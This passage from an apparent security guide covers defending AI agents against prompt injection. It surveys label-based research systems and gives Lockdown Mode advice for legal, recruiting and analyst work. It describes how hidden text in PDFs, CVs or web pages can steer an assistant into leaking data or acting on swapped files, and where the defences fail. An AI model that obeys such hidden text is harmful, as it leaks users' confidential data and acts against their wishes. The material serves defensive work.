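People pay less attention as approval requests pile up, so it helps if an agent asks only when an action would break a policy. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted how many requests this would avoid on the AgentDojo benchmark. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32 without reducing the number of completed tasks, and FIDES reduced it to 19.

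Kolluri and colleagues' own system, Prudentia, also tells the model what the policies are so that it can plan around them. It completed 59% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the agent without labels. No real users took part. The researchers assumed that a person would approve each request in a successful task, so the counts measure interruptions, not how well people judge the requests.

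Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data once. If an email lists ten harmless jobs, endorsing the email replaces ten separate approvals. However, hidden text makes this risky for uploaded files. A buyer may look at the supplier's PDF and endorse it, and the assistant may then act on text the buyer never saw. An endorsement screen would have to show the extracted text and mark where it differs from the visible page.

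### Successors and early deployments

FIDES became available to developers in May 2026 as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Developers label each data source and state what each tool may accept. The framework treats the contents of unlabeled sources as trusted and public, so forgetting one label can undo the protection. Microsoft says it is considering a stricter default.

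Several research systems published in 2026 try to recover more of the lost function:

- Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 attempts at banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.
- *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets an agent that has read untrusted text go on using tools, as long as each use respects the labels.
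- *Flowsh* (2026) stores labels with the files themselves, so that they survive when a session ends or the computer restarts.
- *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied FIDES's rules through a separate enforcement system, which raised the average run from about 6 seconds to 10. The researchers also tried their system, with other policies, in the personal agent OpenClaw and in Microsoft's VS Code Copilot Chat.

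All of these are for people who build agents. An administrator who buys ChatGPT cannot turn on CaMeL in its settings, and OpenAI does not describe Lockdown Mode as tracking data in this way. For now, an organisation that uses a ready-made assistant has to rely mainly on roles, connector permissions and separate sessions. An organisation that commissions its own agent can ask for labels from the start.

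### A legal team reading outside contracts

A legal team receives contracts drafted by the other side and compares them with the company's own confidential agreements. The team cannot avoid untrusted files or private data, so it should cut the connections that could send data out. Everyone who works on the contracts, including support staff, should have the Lockdown Mode role, with memory off and no write actions. If uploading each agreement by hand takes too long, the administrator can allow read access to the current case's folder, but not to the whole archive.

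The lawyers should lose little if the assistant's outside connections are cut, because reading, comparing and drafting need only the documents. Odersky and colleagues use almost the same job to show how few connections an agent needs. Their design gives the agent read access to the contracts, a tool for comparing them, a model without tools to summarise the changes, and permission to write to one output file. The lawyers can check current legislation in an ordinary browser and send their own emails.

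A false summary is the one serious risk that remains under lockdown. The other side has a stake in how the team understands the contract, so a lawyer should read the important clauses on the rendered page before relying on the assistant's summary of them.

The recommendation would change if the team needed the assistant to send documents to clients. A purpose-built agent with labels could allow this for named recipients already entitled to the documents, once the company had tested it. If the team handled only published contracts, ordinary settings might be enough, since little would be worth stealing. If colleagues in sales could open the same folder from unrestricted accounts, the company should restrict those accounts too or remove their access to the folder.

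### A recruiter reading CVs

A recruiter opens files from strangers every day, and some of those strangers hide text in the files. Most of the private data is in the hiring tracker, which the assistant doesn't need in order to read a CV, so the recruiter should disconnect the tracker while the assistant reads CVs.

The recruiter should read each CV in a new Lockdown Mode session with no connectors or memory, and ask for a fixed set of facts, such as qualifications, languages and years of experience. The recruiter then checks these against the visible CV and enters them in the tracker. Using a new session for each CV also prevents one applicant's hidden text from affecting the assessment of another. If checking and copying take an extra minute per CV, they add a little over three hours for 200 CVs.

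Letting the assistant update the tracker would be quicker, and OpenAI's ranking would put this in the medium tier if the tracker were visible only to staff. But the recruiter's session would then combine an untrusted CV, other candidates' data and a write action. Updates are worth allowing only if the vendor confirms, and a test shows, that the tracker cannot load anything from outside. If an outside recruitment agency can also see the tracker, the administrator should not allow updates at all.

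Copying thousands of CVs by hand would take too long, so a purpose-built system would be better. A model without tools would fill in a form, and ordinary software would reject anything that does not fit the expected fields. A system with several agents also needs to keep CV text out of the instructions that one agent gives another, or it could fail as Peters-Gill and colleagues' system did. None of these measures makes a ranking trustworthy, because an applicant can hide false qualifications that fit the form.

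### An analyst who needs live news

An analyst who follows the markets needs live web pages rather than stored copies, and every live page is untrusted content. Of the conditions an attack needs, access to private data is the easiest to remove here. The analyst should search the news in an account with live web access but no connectors, memory or uploaded files, and do confidential work in a separate Lockdown Mode account.

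Material should move only from the news account to the confidential one. A pasted article might contain a hidden instruction that distorts the analysis, but the confidential account has few connections that could carry data out. Moving a draft report to the news account to check one figure against today's news would expose the whole draft.

The analyst's questions can also be confidential. Asking whether a particular company is a takeover target may reveal that the analyst's firm is interested in it, and a hostile page could make the assistant send that question out. A request for the day's news about an industry reveals much less.

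If the questions themselves have to stay secret, the analyst needs a different source. The company could connect a news service it trusts to the Lockdown Mode account, with read-only access. The service would still receive the search terms, so the company should check who can see them and what the contract says about storing them. An allowlist of news websites would be a weaker choice, because the company would have to check the same things for every site.

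If day-old news is good enough, the analyst could try working in Lockdown Mode all the time, although some stored pages may be older than that. If the firm wants one agent to combine its private holdings with live news, it should wait for a product that tracks where data came from and can block web searches containing private information. Until then, a person should pass the news to the agent that has access to the holdings.
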